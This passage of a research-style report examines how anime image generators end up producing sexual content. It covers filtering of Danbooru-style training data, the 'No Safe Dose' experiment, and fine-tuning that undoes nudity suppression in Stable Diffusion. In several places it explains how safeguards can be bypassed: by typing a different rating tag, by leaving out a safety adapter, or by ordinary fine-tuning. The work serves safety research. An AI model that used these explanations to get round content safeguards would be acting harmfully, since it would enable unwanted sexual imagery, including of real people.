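| Model | Pictures the developer says it left out | Rating word |
|---|---|---|
| Waifu Diffusion, early version | Those with an aesthetic score of 6 or lower | Not mentioned |
| Illustrious | Small pictures and a few with extreme sizes or shapes | Yes, including "general" |
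| Animagine XL 4.0 Zero | None mentioned | Four, from "safe" to "explicit" |
| Anima | Photographs, from its two non-anime collections | Four, from "safe" to "explicit" |
| NovelAI Full | None mentioned | Not added automatically |
| NovelAI Curated | Not specified | "General", added automatically in versions 4 and 4.5 |

Park and colleagues removed as little as possible. They kept comics and low-quality drawings that other developers usually discard, because they wanted the model to learn from a wider range of pictures.

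NovelAI describes the Curated training set as somewhat smaller, with "cleaner and more focused images". It recommends the Curated models for general use and for streaming video, where a sensitive image could appear by accident. The Full models were trained on a more comprehensive but less curated dataset, and NovelAI says the first Full model may handle "cruder concepts" more easily. NovelAI does not say which ratings it removed from the Curated set.

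In versions 4 and 4.5, NovelAI adds hidden text to prompts that includes the word for a general rating for the Curated models but not for the Full models. The word would be of little use if the Curated data contained only pictures rated general. NovelAI probably kept some pictures rated sensitive too, although the models may instead have seen pictures with stronger ratings earlier in training.

The text for version 4.5 Curated also makes feet less likely to appear, without explaining why. Feet are hard to draw and are also a common focus of sexualised drawings. For version 5 Curated, NovelAI adds neither the rating word nor the instruction about feet.

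A comparison between Curated and Full would have to account for other differences. The data for version 4 Full is a month newer than that for version 4 Curated. Version 5 Full accepts prompts about twice as long as version 5 Curated does, and longer prompts can change the mix of ratings. The hidden text also differs, so a tester who left it on would measure the combined effect of the data and the added words.

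None of the developers' documents reports how often a model draws sexual content from neutral prompts. Park and colleagues tested which pictures users preferred and whether characters looked right. Cagliostro Research Lab describes its special words, including the ratings, as "carefully weighted and tested", but gives no results. A fair test of NovelAI's two models would turn off the hidden text, give each the same neutral prompts several hundred times, and have people count explicit images, nude images and sexualised poses separately.

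Even a low rate of unrequested sexual images would matter at NovelAI's scale. Ossa and colleagues report that its third model was generating 4.8 million images a day in 2024. A rate of one in a thousand would mean 4,800 unrequested sexual images a day.

### Deletion or labels

The simplest argument for labels is that they let adults choose whether the model produces sexual drawings. A developer who instead deletes sexual pictures from the training data makes that choice for everyone, and also loses whatever else the model could have learned from those pictures about anatomy, characters and drawing styles.

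Labels also mean that developers don't have to find every unwanted picture before training. In *It's the 4th version and you still have not eliminated text from the dataset?*, a discussion of Animagine, a user complained about text in the generated pictures. A member of Cagliostro Research Lab replied that nobody could check 8.4 million images by hand, that automated tools also had trouble finding text, and that users could exclude it with a negative prompt.

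The same reasoning applies only partly to sexual content. A developer who can't find the pictures to delete them can't label them either. But once a model has learned a concept from labelled pictures, users may be able to steer it away from similar content that it learned from unlabelled ones. They wouldn't have that control if the developer had deleted the labelled pictures.

The main objection to these labels is that they make users responsible for safety. Users have to know that a rating word exists and which one the model learned. Illustrious uses "general", while Animagine and Anima use "safe", a rating that used to include swimsuits on Danbooru. NovelAI's user guide, *Tagging*, covers special words for quality, appearance, year and dataset, but not the rating word that the service itself added to some prompts.

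Users can use the same rating tags to avoid sexual content or to request it. A company that runs the model on its own website can add the mild rating to every prompt or block the others, but it can't do that once people have downloaded the model. Someone who wants to make a sexual fake of a real person can then type a different rating. Making that image would be harder with a model that had never learned to draw nudity.

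Which policy works better depends on the kind of content. Suppose the word "general" works 98% of the time in the earlier example, and the model otherwise draws as if the word were absent. Questionable and explicit images then fall from 10% to 0.2%, or one in 500. Deletion would bring them to zero if every rating were correct, so it is the better choice for a children's website. The rating word works better for sensitive images, reducing them to 0.6%, whereas deleting the two strongest ratings and using no rating word leaves them at 33%.

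A developer can also do both, by deleting the questionable and explicit pictures and keeping the rating words on the rest. With the same invented figure of 98%, that would leave no questionable or explicit images and about 0.7% sensitive ones. NovelAI may have done something like this with its version 4 Curated model. A sexualised pose that an uploader rated "general" would still get past both the deletion and the rating word.

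## What removing unsafe pictures changes

An image generator can draw things its training pictures don't show, so deleting every sexual picture may not stop it from making sexual images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on seven sets of pictures with different amounts of unsafe material. Removing everything that their detector flagged made unsafe images less common, but about one test image in six was still unsafe.

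### One model, seven training sets

The generator, PRX, has an image network of 1.2 billion weights and a pretrained text encoder, T5-Gemma, which is not updated during training. The researchers used three public collections of AI-generated pictures. Most of the pictures came from FLUX, an image generator made by Black Forest Labs, where Friedrich works, and the rest came from Midjourney. A detector called LlavaGuard checked all 7.94 million pictures and flagged about 96,000 (1.2%). LlavaGuard's nine categories include nudity and sexual content, but also violence, weapons and drugs, hate, self-harm and disasters.

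A training set's unsafe share is the fraction of its pictures that the detector flags. The researchers changed this share by deleting flagged pictures, adding copies of them, or choosing smaller sets. Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 from prompts meant to produce unsafe content and 1,000 from neutral prompts. The researchers used LlavaGuard to judge the images.

| Training pictures | Unsafe pictures among them | Unsafe share | Unsafe test images |
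|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

The measured rates depend heavily on the detector. For the 0% model, four detectors gave rates between 9.2% and 19.3%. But on all four, the 0% model had the lowest rate of the large-scale models, followed by the 1.2% model and then the 5% model. Tripling the size of the image network barely changed the results.

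Chance also affects the results, because training starts from random numbers. The researchers trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each and generated five batches of images from every copy. The averages were 17.7% and 21.8%, about the same gap as in the table, but single batches from the 0% models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. In the published results for both models, the first row and the first column of figures are identical, which looks like a copying error. The final results of a separate pair of training runs were more reassuring, agreeing to within 0.4 percentage points at 0%, 1.2% and 9.6%.

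### Share, number and repetition

A larger unsafe share usually means more unsafe pictures, so separating the effects of share and number requires the smaller sets as well as the four large ones. The model trained on 1 million pictures with an unsafe share of 1.2% had an eighth as many different unsafe pictures as the model trained on the large set with the same share, but its rate was about the same (21.5% against 20.6%, a difference that could be chance). Putting all 96,000 unsafe pictures into a set of 1 million raised the rate to 26.2%. The share therefore seems to matter more than the number. The set of 100,000 doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because it had too little variety.

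Repetition complicates the comparison. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 pictures at a time, or 25.6 million pictures counting repeats. Each picture was therefore used about three times in the 7.94 million set and about 26 times in a set of 1 million. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures accounted for roughly 310,000 of those uses with the larger set and 2.5 million with the smaller.

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the share of unsafe pictures in the training data matters more than how often training repeats them. They trained a model with a 0.6% unsafe share for twice as long, which doubled its exposure to unsafe pictures, but its rate of unsafe outputs went only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share at the normal training length gave 20.0%. These results support their view that the share matters most, but they did the longer run only once, and the difference between 18.8%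 and 20.0% could be due to chance because each figure comes from 4,000 images. They limit their claim to models with the same training budget.

The percentage of pictures in the filtered dataset that are still unsafe is therefore more informative to a developer than the count. A few thousand missed pictures matter much less among 4 million than among 100,000.

### Why the curve flattens

The first 1.2% of unsafe pictures added four percentage points to the rate of unsafe images. Going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues describe the pattern with this curve:

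*q* = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16)

Here *p* is the unsafe share and *q* is the rate of unsafe test images, both in per cent. With no unsafe pictures, the fraction is zero and the rate is 16.6%. At a share of 1.2%, the fraction is one half, so the rate has risen by half of its possible increase. The rate never passes about 27%, however large the share. This is probably because a model needs relatively few examples to learn what a naked body or a wound looks like, and learns little more from further examples.

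The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The curve has four adjustable parameters, and the experiment tested only four shares of unsafe pictures, so the curve was almost bound to fit well.

The way the researchers built the sets may also have flattened the curve. The large sets with shares of 5% and 9.6% repeated the same 96,000 unsafe pictures instead of adding new ones. The model might have learned more from 829,000 different ones. The copying also lowered the share of nudity and sexual content among the unsafe pictures. These two categories made up about 42% of the originals but only two-ninths of the copies, because the researchers added equal numbers from all nine categories.

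The next table uses those proportions to estimate the share of nude and sexual pictures. The last column uses the paper's results by category, including figures that Friedrich and colleagues gave for the 1 million sets in the first version.

| Training set | Total unsafe share | Nude or sexual pictures (estimate) | Test images flagged as nude or sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
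| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 4.0% | 10.3% |

The set with the most sexual material also produced the most sexual images, so for this kind of content the curve may still have been rising. That set's smaller size probably doesn't explain the result, because the other set of 1 million scored lower than its large counterpart. But this is only one model, and the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

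Only 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts were requests for nudity or sexual content. If all the flagged images came from those prompts, about one in four of them produced a flagged image with the 0% model, and about one in two did with the model in the last row.

### What remains at 0%

A share of 0% means that LlavaGuard flagged nothing. Three other detectors checked the same pictures, and 14.7% were flagged by at least one of them. Most of these flags came from a single strict detector, and only 1.0% of the pictures were flagged by at least two of the three.

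Friedrich and colleagues argue that 1.0% is far too little to explain the remaining unsafe images. That argument is weak on its own, because their main result is that a share of 1.2% can add four percentage points. Their better evidence is that the rate fell only to 13.6% when they retrained the model without the pictures that any of the four detectors had flagged.

Another model, trained on about 1.5 million real web pictures that LlavaGuard classified as safe, had a rate of 23.1%. This was higher than with synthetic pictures, so the problem is not limited to AI-generated training data. The real pictures came from MONET, whose own safety scoring gave none of them a score above 0.5, yet at least one of the four detectors flagged 6.1%. Developers who call their data clean could therefore be using quite different standards.

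The researchers think the image network can combine harmless things it has learned into something unsafe. For example, a model might combine bare shoulders, beachwear and classical statues to produce a nude that was not in its training data. They haven't shown this directly, but they did show that chance affects whether a prompt produces an unsafe image. When they ran 256 prompts 16 times each on the 0% model, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did.

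### The text encoder's part

Changing the text encoder lowered the remaining rate more than stricter filtering did. The researchers repeated the training with CLIP and with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to make it less sensitive to unsafe concepts.

| Text encoder | Unsafe test images at 0% | Unsafe test images at 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

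Filtering helped by a similar amount with each encoder, so a developer can combine filtering with a safety-trained encoder. The fall from 16.6% to 9.6% overstates the benefit of safety training, because ordinary CLIP accounts for nearly two of the seven points. For a developer who already uses CLIP, the relevant fall is from 14.7% to 9.6%.

In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining unsafe images mainly to the text encoder, T5-Gemma, which had separately learned from web text. To test this, they later calculated the average difference between the encoder's output for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 neutral ones, and removed it while generating images. The unsafe rate was 16.8%, compared with 15.6% when they left the encoder's output alone. In the current version, they therefore attribute more of these images to the image network. However, the test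 rules out only the simplest explanation, since an encoder could represent unsafe ideas in a more complicated way.

It's also unclear whether a user who asks for something unsafe gets a milder version of the request from SafeCLIP or an unrelated image. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), a paper on a later encoder of the same kind, counts sexual images with NudeNet, which misses clothed sexual poses.

Developers have to choose the encoder early, because the image network is trained to use one encoder's output. Someone fine-tuning an existing anime checkpoint can't easily replace its encoder.

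### Neutral prompts and image quality

The main percentages come from a test in which nine out of ten prompts sought unsafe content. On the neutral prompts, about 1% of each model's images were flagged as unsafe. The lowest rate, 0.5%, came from the model trained on the large dataset with 9.6% unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues attribute these few flagged images to detector error.

The models would look much more alike if fewer prompts were meant to produce unsafe content. If only one in ten were, the overall rate would be about 2.9% for the 0% model and 3.4% for the large 9.6% model, instead of 16.6% and 26.4%. The neutral test was also small, with 5 to 15 flagged images out of 1,000 for each model, so it could easily have missed an increase from 1% to 1.5%.

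Filtering did not measurably harm image quality. The researchers generated 30,000 images per model from MS COCO captions and compared them with real photographs using FID, a measure of how much two collections of images differ. The 0% model scored 28.1 and the 1.2% model scored 27.9, where lower is better. Measures of how well the images matched their prompts and how much people would like them also changed little.

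Filtering caused more problems for Stable Diffusion 2.0. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI said that its adult-content filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company then loosened the filter for version 2.1 and reported better anatomy and hands.

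The two findings are compatible. The experiment removed 1.2% of the pictures, whereas Stability AI's filter evidently removed many harmless ones too. According to a model card hosted by Microsoft, the developers of version 2 removed pictures using a "conservative" threshold of 0.1 on the detector's unsafe score. A model can also get worse at drawing bodies while its average quality on everyday captions stays the same.

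### Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL

Before this experiment, much of the evidence on filtering came from comparing versions of Stable Diffusion. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL to generate ten images each for 1,334 prompts. Most prompts came from users, and most of those were sexual. The Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged 20.9% of the images from version 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from XL.

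Version 1.5 was trained on unfiltered web pictures. Filtering the training pictures for version 2 appears to have worked for plainly sexual prompts, but less well for prompts that named artists known for nudes. Version 2.1 still drew nude women for some of these, and in one case left sensitive areas uncovered although the prompt asked for clothes, apparently because it had learned nudity as part of the artist's style. Artist tags from an imageboard could cause the same problem.

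The exact scores are open to some doubt. Wu and colleagues compared the safety checker with human labels on 1,992 images and found that it was right 80.2% of the time. Because 1,697 of those images were safe, labelling every image safe would have been right 85.2% of the time. However, a second detector ranked the three versions in the same order.

A larger problem is that filtering wasn't the only change between versions. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a new text encoder along with the filtered data, and a new encoder can change the unsafe rate by itself. XL's image network is three times as large as its predecessors'. Stability AI has not disclosed XL's training data, so Wu and colleagues could only speculate that the company had filtered it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that people also used the filtered versions less for sexual content, but warns that model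 design and user preferences may have contributed.

Comparing version 2.0 with 2.1 would have been more informative, but Wu and colleagues did not test 2.0. Stability AI made 2.1 by training 2.0 further with a looser filter, so those two versions have more in common than 1.5 and 2.1 do. Besides nudity in general, the company's reasons for filtering included the combination of adult content and pictures of children in one model. Its head at the time, Emad Mostaque, argued that nobody had explained why a model should include both, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*.

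Other tests give very different figures. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, gave ten popular Stable Diffusion models prompts that asked directly for harmful content. On average, only 35.5% of the images were safe. The safest model, Stable Diffusion 3, reached 55%. A score such as XL's 11.3% therefore depends on the prompts and the detector as much as on the model.

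Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the overall unsafe rate rose by about six percentage points a year. Nudity stayed roughly flat while hate and self-harm rose most steeply, which would make sense if developers mainly filter sexual pictures.

### How much applies to Danbooru

Danbooru's share of unsafe pictures is far above the range tested in the experiment. *Danbooru2021* puts questionable and explicit pictures at roughly a quarter of the board, and a count of its metadata on GitHub gives about 22%. The highest unsafe share in the experiment was 9.6%, and the highest share of nude or sexual pictures was about 4%.

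Extending the curve to the board gives a rough idea of what different filters might achieve. The last two rows use the invented error rates from the earlier worked example.

| Filtering | Unsafe share | Unsafe test images predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 26.9% |
| Explicit pictures removed | 17% | 26.7% |
| Only the milder ratings kept | 1% | 21.3% |
| Milder ratings kept, then a detector | 0.1% | 17.2% |

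If the curve holds, removing only explicit pictures barely lowers the rate. Removing the questionable ones as well lowers it by more than five percentage points, and cutting the unsafe share from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by about four more. But the first two rows of the table are extrapolated. If the curve for sexual content keeps rising beyond 4%, as the results by category suggest, partial filtering would help more than the table shows.

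The finding that fewer unsafe training pictures lead to fewer unsafe generated images probably applies to anime. It held for several detectors and encoders, and nudity and sexual content followed the unsafe share of the training data more closely than any other category. Filtering an imageboard dataset probably won't bring the rate to zero either. The remaining rate could be higher than 16.6%, because pictures with mild ratings include a lot of swimwear and underwear. It also matters that PRX was trained from scratch, because most anime developers start from a checkpoint that may already be able to draw nudity.

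The finding on image quality is harder to transfer. Removing a quarter of a dataset is a much bigger change than removing 1.2%, and many of the removed pictures would show how bodies are built.

The result for neutral prompts is the least likely to apply to anime generators. Only 0.5% of the images the large model produced from these prompts were unsafe, although 9.6% of its training pictures were. Its captions probably described the unsafe content well enough for the model to keep it separate from everything else. Imageboard tags are less complete, and Wagner and Cetinic's one-word test shows that short neutral prompts can produce many unsafe images.

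The experiment also didn't count clothed, sexualised poses separately. Deleting nude pictures might make such poses rarer by removing the drawings from which the model learns them most strongly, or more common by making suggestive drawings a larger share of the training set.

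## Why fine-tuning on harmless anime pictures can bring nudity back

Anime developers whose starting checkpoint can already draw nudity can try concept suppression, which means training the model a little further so that it stops drawing a particular thing. But the suppression can wear off when someone fine-tunes the model again, even on pictures without nudity. *Safety Alignment Backfires* tested this with Danbooru drawings and found that 1,000 hand-checked ones were enough to undo most of the suppression.

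### What suppression does

Suppression changes how the network responds to a word. Let *ε₀* be the original network's prediction of the noise, *c* a prompt that names nudity and ∅ an empty prompt. The difference *ε₀*(*x_t*, *t*, *c*) − *ε₀*(*x_t*, *t*, ∅) is then the effect that the word has on the picture. Two common methods treat this effect differently:

- **ESD** trains the network to predict *ε₀*(*x_t*, *t*, ∅) − *λ*[*ε₀*(*x_t*, *t*, *c*) − *ε₀*(*x_t*, *t*, ∅)] when the prompt is *c*. The word then pushes the picture away from nudity, much as a negative prompt would. *λ* sets the strength of the push.
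- **SDD** trains the network to make the same prediction for *c* as for an empty prompt, so the word has no effect.

A developer can teach the model a new response to a word in the prompt by changing the model's weights or by storing the change in a separate safety adapter. Neither method retrains the model from scratch without the nude pictures it learned from.

### The test with Danbooru pictures

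The researchers, at the Korean university KAIST, applied both methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had invented one of the methods, SDD, in earlier work. They then fine-tuned the suppressed models on pictures from Pokémon, which show no humans, from the ninja series Naruto, or from Danbooru. For the Danbooru set, they kept 1,000 of more than 10,000 random non-explicit pictures. A program captioned each one, and the researchers checked that the captions contained no harmful words.

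The table shows the percentage of test images in which a detector found exposed breasts, genitals or buttocks. In the adapter rows, the suppression was also implemented as an adapter.

| Suppression | Fine-tuning | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD | Whole model | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD | Adapter | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
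| SDD | Whole model | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD | Adapter | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

The first row is a control. Fine-tuning on Danbooru slightly lowered the rate of the model without suppression, so the drawings did not make every model more explicit. Before fine-tuning, ESD on the whole model kept the rate 45 percentage points below that of the unsuppressed model. Fine-tuning on Danbooru reduced that gap to 12.5 points, removing nearly three-quarters of the benefit. Fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures removed about a third.

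Fine-tuning on Danbooru pictures weakened the suppression of nudity most in all four models, but the experiment can't show why. These pictures were more suggestive than the others, and they also differed in drawing style and the number of people shown. If the suggestive pictures were responsible, keeping only the board's milder ratings would not solve the problem, because those ratings allow suggestive drawings of clothed people.

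These percentages are averages over four sets of prompts, two with open requests for nudity and two with ambiguous wording. The researchers also tested neutral prompts but left them out of the average. The next table shows the results for each type of prompt, for models fine-tuned on Danbooru.

| Model | Openly sexual prompts | Ambiguous prompts | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 74% → 72% | 39% → 33% | 14% → 23% |
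| ESD, whole model | 19% → 63.5% | 4% → 16.5% | 1% → 9% |
| SDD, adapter | 6% → 62% | 1.5% → 15% | 1% → 19% |

Most of the increase came from prompts that asked for nudity and produced it again. Neutral prompts matter more to an ordinary user, and with SDD almost one in five of the resulting images was flagged, compared with 14% for the original model before any suppression or fine-tuning. The unsuppressed model also produced more flagged images on neutral prompts after fine-tuning on Danbooru, but not after fine-tuning on Pokémon or Naruto. The Danbooru drawings therefore seem to have done more than undo the suppression.

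### How the nudity returns

The researchers generated images at intervals during fine-tuning and found that nudity came back before the images looked like anime. They think the model's weights first move back towards their original state and then adapt to the new style.

A made-up example with a single weight shows how this could happen. Suppose the weight is 10 in the original model and suppression lowers it to 6. The value that best predicts the noise in the new drawings is 11, which is close to the original because that model had already learned from a huge number of pictures of people. Fine-tuning therefore raises the weight from 6 to 11. Four points of that increase undo the suppression, and only one adapts the model to anime.

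If this is right, the style adapter has learned the opposite of the safety adapter. The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they subtracted the style adapter from the original model, which in the example would lower the weight from 10 to 5. The model then drew less nudity, even when the prompt asked for it. Second, they used five photographs of sports shoes to train one adapter on a suppressed model and another on the original model. They added each adapter to the original model and prompted it for nudity. With the first adapter, 62% of the images were harmful, compared with 32% with the second, so the first had apparently learned to add nudity. The shoe test is the stronger evidence, because the subtraction result rests on sample images rather than a measured rate.

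Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found the same effect independently. They used ESD to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 forget 100 celebrities, then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. A face-recognition program identified the forgotten people in 14% of the images before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. The researchers also saw suppressed objects appear unrequested, such as a car in a picture of an aeroplane.

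They offer a mathematical explanation for a simplified, linear model. Each fine-tuning picture changes the weights in some direction, and the forgotten concept occupies certain directions too. If suppression was complete, the part of the training signal that falls within the concept's directions is at least

2 √(1 − *α_t*) √*γ*

where *γ* measures the overlap between the two sets of directions, and 1 − *α_t* grows with the amount of noise in the picture. Drawings of clothed people plausibly overlap with nudity, since both involve bodies. The researchers conclude that any overlap makes some relearning inevitable, but the formula is weaker than that. It defines *γ* by the direction with the least overlap, so if even one fine-tuning direction has nothing to do with the concept, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

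### Training the adapters separately

*Safety Alignment Backfires* proposes training the safety adapter and the style adapter separately on the original model, then adding both at the end. The developer removes the safety adapter before training the style adapter, so that training has no suppression to undo. In the single-weight example, the safety adapter lowers the original weight of 10 by 4 and the style adapter raises it by 1, which gives 7.

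On Danbooru, training the adapters separately gave rates of 8.5% with ESD and 2.3% with SDD, compared with 25.3% and 38.5% when the style adapter was trained on top of the safety adapter. On neutral prompts the rates were 4% and 1%. These low rates also make it less likely that detector errors explain the earlier increases. The detector sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts and might make more mistakes on drawings, but the separately trained models were fine-tuned on the same anime pictures, so such mistakes should have raised their rates too.

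The remedy suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers and keeps the weights private, because the company can attach the safety adapter whenever it generates images, whatever the customer's pictures contain. The researchers had such services in mind. They mention that fine-tuning a suppressed model on photographs of one person's face could lead to nude images of that person, but they withheld those results for ethical reasons. But someone who downloads the parts separately can leave out the safety adapter, and someone who downloads a combined model can weaken the suppression with ordinary fine-tuning.

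Other researchers have tried to make suppression last however the model is later trained. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary suppression leaves the model's weights at a safe setting surrounded by unsafe ones, so a small change in almost any direction can bring the content back. Their method, ResAlign, simulates fine-tuning during suppression and penalises any harmful ability that returns. It can only simulate kinds of fine-tuning that its developers thought of, although they varied the pictures and training methods to make it more general.

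In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared ResAlign with older methods and with their own, SHACE. They suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model on four photographs of a dog. The table shows how often prompts meant to produce nudity succeeded.

| Method | Before | After the dog photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% |
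| ESD | 44% | 50% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% |

The detector in this test also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies, so the rates are not comparable with KAIST's, but the changes after fine-tuning are still informative. Before fine-tuning, Co-Erasing looked as good as SHACE, so a safety test before release could not have distinguished them. UCE, which edits the network's response to particular words by direct calculation, had barely changed in the celebrity test, but here its failure rate almost doubled. A celebrity's name is a much narrower target than nudity, which many different words and pictures can suggest.

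SHACE is based on the finding that fine-tuning changes some of the network's attention heads, the small units that connect words to parts of the picture, much less than others. It protects 30 of the most stable heads by applying the suppression elsewhere. The evidence for choosing stable heads is mixed. In a test that suppressed guns, the failure rate rose from 0% to 34% when no heads were protected. Protecting the stable heads kept it at 6%, but protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable, kept it at 4%. Protecting the stable heads worked better only against prompts that a program had optimised to defeat the suppression.

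### Newer models and different kinds of fine-tuning

Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and many anime generators now start from SDXL. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 suppression methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and some of them on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. They measure how well safety lasts as 1/(1 + *e*^Δ), where Δ is the increase in harmful images after fine-tuning. Under the formula as written, a model that doesn't change scores 0.5, and one that becomes less safe scores lower.

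By that standard, the results for SDXL depend heavily on the pictures and captions. Only one of the four methods tested scored below 0.5 after fine-tuning on artistic and medical pictures, but three did after fine-tuning with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi. Stable Diffusion 3 gave similar scores for the two methods tested on it. The problem therefore affects newer models too, but the scores cover violence and weapons as well as nudity, and none of the pictures came from an imageboard.

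Human raters also saw this effect in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), where 12 of 43 images they had rated safe moved to another category after fine-tuning.

Adapters change less than training the whole model does, but they don't always leave the suppression more intact. Alam and colleagues found that six of their 11 methods held up better with an adapter, although the adapters also had less training. In the KAIST test, SDD did worse with one. The difference may depend on where the suppression is. When the KAIST researchers put ESD into the model's own weights and then trained an adapter on Pokémon, the share of images that a classifier judged unsafe barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.9%. When the suppression was also in an adapter, the share rose from 3.9% to 20.0%.

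The small size of the fine-tuning sets is a bigger gap in the evidence. With Pokémon pictures, larger sets generally led to more unsafe images over time. With small ones, nudity returned early and then declined as the model learned to copy the few pictures it had. The largest sets had about 1,000 pictures, whereas Illustrious and its rivals learned from millions. The captions used to train those models also contained tags, and often ratings, that might tie suggestive content to particular words, while the KAIST captions were ordinary descriptions.

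### Suppressed or never learned

Harmless fine-tuning can return a model to its state before nudity was suppressed. If nude pictures were removed before the first training, the model has no such state to return to, so fine-tuning has much less nudity to bring back.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried to make image classifiers forget certain training pictures, which lowered their accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Further training on only the other pictures raised that accuracy to nearly 100%, so information about the forgotten pictures must have survived in the weights.

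Friedrich and colleagues' generator still produced some nude or sexual images after they filtered out every training picture that their detector flagged. *HOSE* (2026), a paper on another suppression method, describes the removal of explicit pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data as a first line of defence that users can get around by fine-tuning. Users who fine-tune on nude pictures certainly can, because they can teach a model content that was missing from its original training data. Suppression doesn't reliably stop them either. Li, Xiong and colleagues say that no existing suppression method, including theirs, guarantees protection against deliberate relearning.

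A carefully filtered Danbooru set is therefore not enough for an anime developer if the starting checkpoint has only had its nudity suppressed. The developer has to test the model again after fine-tuning, including with neutral prompts. It is harder to say how much safer a filtered checkpoint would be, because none of these experiments compares a suppressed generator with an otherwise identical one that never saw nudity. A researcher could make that comparison with Friedrich and colleagues' models by suppressing nudity in the one trained on the unfiltered pictures, fine-tuning it and the 0% model on the same 1,000 Danbooru drawings, and counting the nude images from each.

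## Automatic tagging and model-sharing sites

Fine-tuning needs captions as well as pictures, and writing captions by hand takes a long time. Many people instead use an auto-tagger, a program that predicts board-style tags for any picture. The most common auto-taggers were trained on Danbooru data, so people who have never visited the board often use its vocabulary to train adapters.

### How an auto-tagger labels a picture

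DeepDanbooru and the WD taggers, published by a developer called SmilingWolf, are image classifiers with one output for each tag they know. The tagger gives tag *i* a score *p_i* between 0 and 1. During training, the usual program compares the scores with the board's labels, where *y_i* is 1 if the picture has the tag and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusts the network to reduce

−Σ_*i* [*y_i* ln *p_i* + (1 − *y_i*) ln(1 − *p_i*)]

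To label a new picture, the user chooses a threshold, and the program writes down every tag that scores above it.

This formula counts a missing tag as a "no", although on Danbooru it often means only that nobody added it. If users add a tag to a fraction *s* of the pictures it fits, and nothing in the pictures shows which ones they chose, the score that minimises the error for those pictures is *s*. Branwen guessed that some rarer tags appear on fewer than 10% of the pictures they fit. A tagger would give those tags scores below 0.1, and with a threshold of, say, 0.35 it would never write them. If users seldom tag a certain suggestive posture, automatic captions will mention it even less often than users' own tags do.

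A tagger can use only the board's tags for any picture. For a photograph of a woman in a red dress, it might output the tags for one girl, a red dress and a white background. The board uses the "one girl" tag for a lone female figure of any age, so the caption describes a grown woman as a girl.

The tagger determines which words the adapter connects with the photograph. If the adapter runs on an anime checkpoint, those words already have meanings that the checkpoint learned from the board. A user who types them gets the new subject together with whatever the checkpoint learned to associate with the same tags from the board's pictures. The vocabulary matters less on a checkpoint that never learned board tags, because the words have fewer associations.

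Taggers can also help with moderation. Wagner and Cetinic give the example of Haidra, a decentralised computing service that uses DeepDanbooru to recognise and block abusive images on its hardware.

CivitAI's training tool now includes a tagger. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of the site's changelog, describes a button that labels a whole dataset with tags or sentences and can add sentences to pictures that already have tags. By default, the tagger leaves out tags about poor picture quality or the picture's source. In October 2026 CivitAI stopped checking training captions and now checks only the trigger word, which users type to activate an adapter. The site may have other ways to detect a sexual training set.

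### Two years of images on CivitAI

Wagner and Cetinic collected records of 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models that users published on CivitAI. The images date from November 2022 to December 2024. CivitAI sorts images into five levels loosely based on film ratings, from suitable for all ages to extreme adult content. The researchers counted everything above the mildest level as not safe for work, so their figures include images that are only suggestive.

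| Month | Images posted | Share above the mildest level |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 41% |
| February 2023 | 65,916 | 51% |
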